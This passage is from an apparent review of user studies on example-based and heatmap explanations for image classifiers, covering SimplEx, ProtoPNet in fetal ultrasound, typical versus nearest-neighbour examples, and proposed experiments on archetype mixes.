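One of the heatmaps came from a separate network that highlights the most conspicuous object in any picture, and it did not use the classifier at all. People who saw it caught 46.2 per cent of the wrong dog labels, more than with any other explanation. They also rejected more correct labels, so their overall accuracy on dogs was 61.7 per cent, the same as with the confidence score alone. That accuracy was still higher than with neighbours from the classifier's own latent space, so the less faithful explanation led to better judgements.

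### Choosing clearer examples

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested whether better-chosen examples help people spot more of a model's errors. Their 98 participants judged a network's classifications of 36 handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the classifications were wrong. Everyone saw three training images of the predicted digit. One group saw the nearest neighbours, measured using the network's activations and the weights of its head. The other group saw images that closely matched a typical version of the digit, built from the median value of each pixel. The network influences this second choice through the image regions that the method compares, which it selects for their effect on the network's predictions.

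Participants rated each of the model's digit readings from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning that the reading looked right. The group shown typical examples rated wrong readings 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 for the group shown neighbours. Both groups rated correct readings about 4.3. The group shown typical examples also judged more readings correctly overall (70 per cent compared with 65) and took about 13 seconds per digit instead of 16. The study had no group without examples, so it shows that typical examples worked better than neighbours, but not that either is better than no examples.

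The typical examples were also further from the digit being explained, at an average distance of 6.9 compared with 4.9. The formula that ranks them compares each training image with the typical version of its class and doesn't use the digit being explained. Unless another step shortlists the images first, every digit given the same label gets the same three images. The typical examples helped people more, even though they carried less information about the individual decision.

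### Clinicians' opinions and clinicians' estimates

Crabbé and colleagues asked ten clinicians about SimplEx, using only the case in which it explains Joe as a mixture of Bill and Max. The clinicians rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5.

| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are important | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal weights would lose valuable information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
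| It is important to know which features make patients similar or different | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinicians should be able to choose the corpus | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Had Bill not died of his cancer, this would cast doubt on Joe's prediction | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Crabbé and colleagues conclude that most of the clinicians found that equal weights hide valuable information, but five out of ten is not a majority. With so few people, even six out of ten is compatible with anything from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths of clinicians agreeing. The study helps identify which features of SimplEx interest doctors, and the strong support for feature information is worth following up. Six clinicians would have doubted Joe's prediction if Bill had survived, but nobody had to decide whether a prediction was right, so the study could not show whether such doubts would catch errors.

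In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured clinicians' decisions. Nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. They judged 65 images, first without help, then with the estimates of an adapted ProtoPNet, and finally with its prototypes and heatmaps as well. The researchers simplified the network so that four prototypes accounted for 80 per cent of its reasoning on average, so the display left out less of that reasoning than usual.

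The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days with the network's estimates, and to 14.3 days with explanations. The second improvement was not statistically significant. The researchers' test treated the stages as separate groups, but comparing each clinician with their own earlier result leads to the same conclusion (p ≈ 0.35). With explanations, six clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. The network's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

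Nicolson and colleagues also measured over-reliance, when a clinician moved towards a network estimate that was less accurate than the clinician's own first estimate, and under-reliance, when a clinician ignored a more accurate one. With explanations, under-reliance was the more common mistake. The share of appropriate responses rose from 65.8 to 69.2 per cent, which was not significant. Confidence rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, but this may have been because the clinicians were doing the task for the third time. The study therefore gives no good evidence that prototypes caused misplaced trust, though ten people are too few to rule it out.

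### Whether opinions predict decisions

Ford and Keane would have missed the benefit of typical examples if they had collected only opinions, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples, or in their trust and satisfaction. In HIVE, participants rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and lowered this to 3.5 after learning how well they had done. Yet on average they wanted a model without explanations to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations.

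Opinions can still be informative. In the ultrasound study, the clinicians who found the explanations helpful also tended to improve. They gave this opinion after judging 65 images with explanations, whereas the SimplEx clinicians had seen one case. Nothing the researchers recorded before the final stage predicted who would benefit.

Recent studies often combine ratings with tasks, but the tasks don't necessarily measure whether people can detect a model's errors. In *ProDG* (2026), participants saw an image and two explanations, one made from the network's highest-scoring classes and one from random classes, and chose the explanation that better matched the image. A viewer can choose correctly because the first explanation looks more like the image, even if the network's prediction is wrong. *DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 people to rate how consistently prototypes showed the same part and to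 complete a retrieval task that measures how well people can predict the model's reasoning, but not to judge whether a prediction was right.

Fewer claims about these explanations hold up when studies measure people's decisions. Neighbouring examples helped people more than heatmaps did when judging everyday objects, and people found more errors with typical examples than with near ones. The evidence does not show that prototypes help people catch errors better than the prediction alone. Clinicians approved of SimplEx's weights, but nobody has tested whether the weights help people catch errors.

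An experiment can show whether faithfulness itself helps people only if it varies faithfulness and keeps the explanation format the same. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this with heatmaps of time series for a simulated classifier, so the researchers know exactly which part of the series determines each answer. Different groups see heatmaps that overlap with that part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, then predict the classifier's answers. A similar experiment on example-based explanations could replace some of the true nearest neighbours in latent space with images that look just as similar but lie further away.

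### Archetype mixes remain untested

No study appears to have tested archetype mixes with users. Wedenborg and colleagues illustrate their archetypes with training images, and the clinicians in the SimplEx study saw a mix of two real patients.

The results for neighbours may not carry over to archetypes, because the studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Ford and Keane showed examples only from the predicted class, while a mix of archetypes can include a competing class. If a network misclassifies a 4 as a 9, a weight of 40 per cent on an extreme 4 might prompt a viewer to look again. But the viewer might also mistake the other 60 per cent for the probability of a 9. Ford and Keane's results also favour typical examples, whereas archetypes are extreme.

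A first experiment could show one group only the prediction, a second group the prediction and the archetype images, and a third group the prediction, the images and their weights. Comparing how often each group accepts right and wrong predictions would show whether adding the weights helps people more than the images alone.
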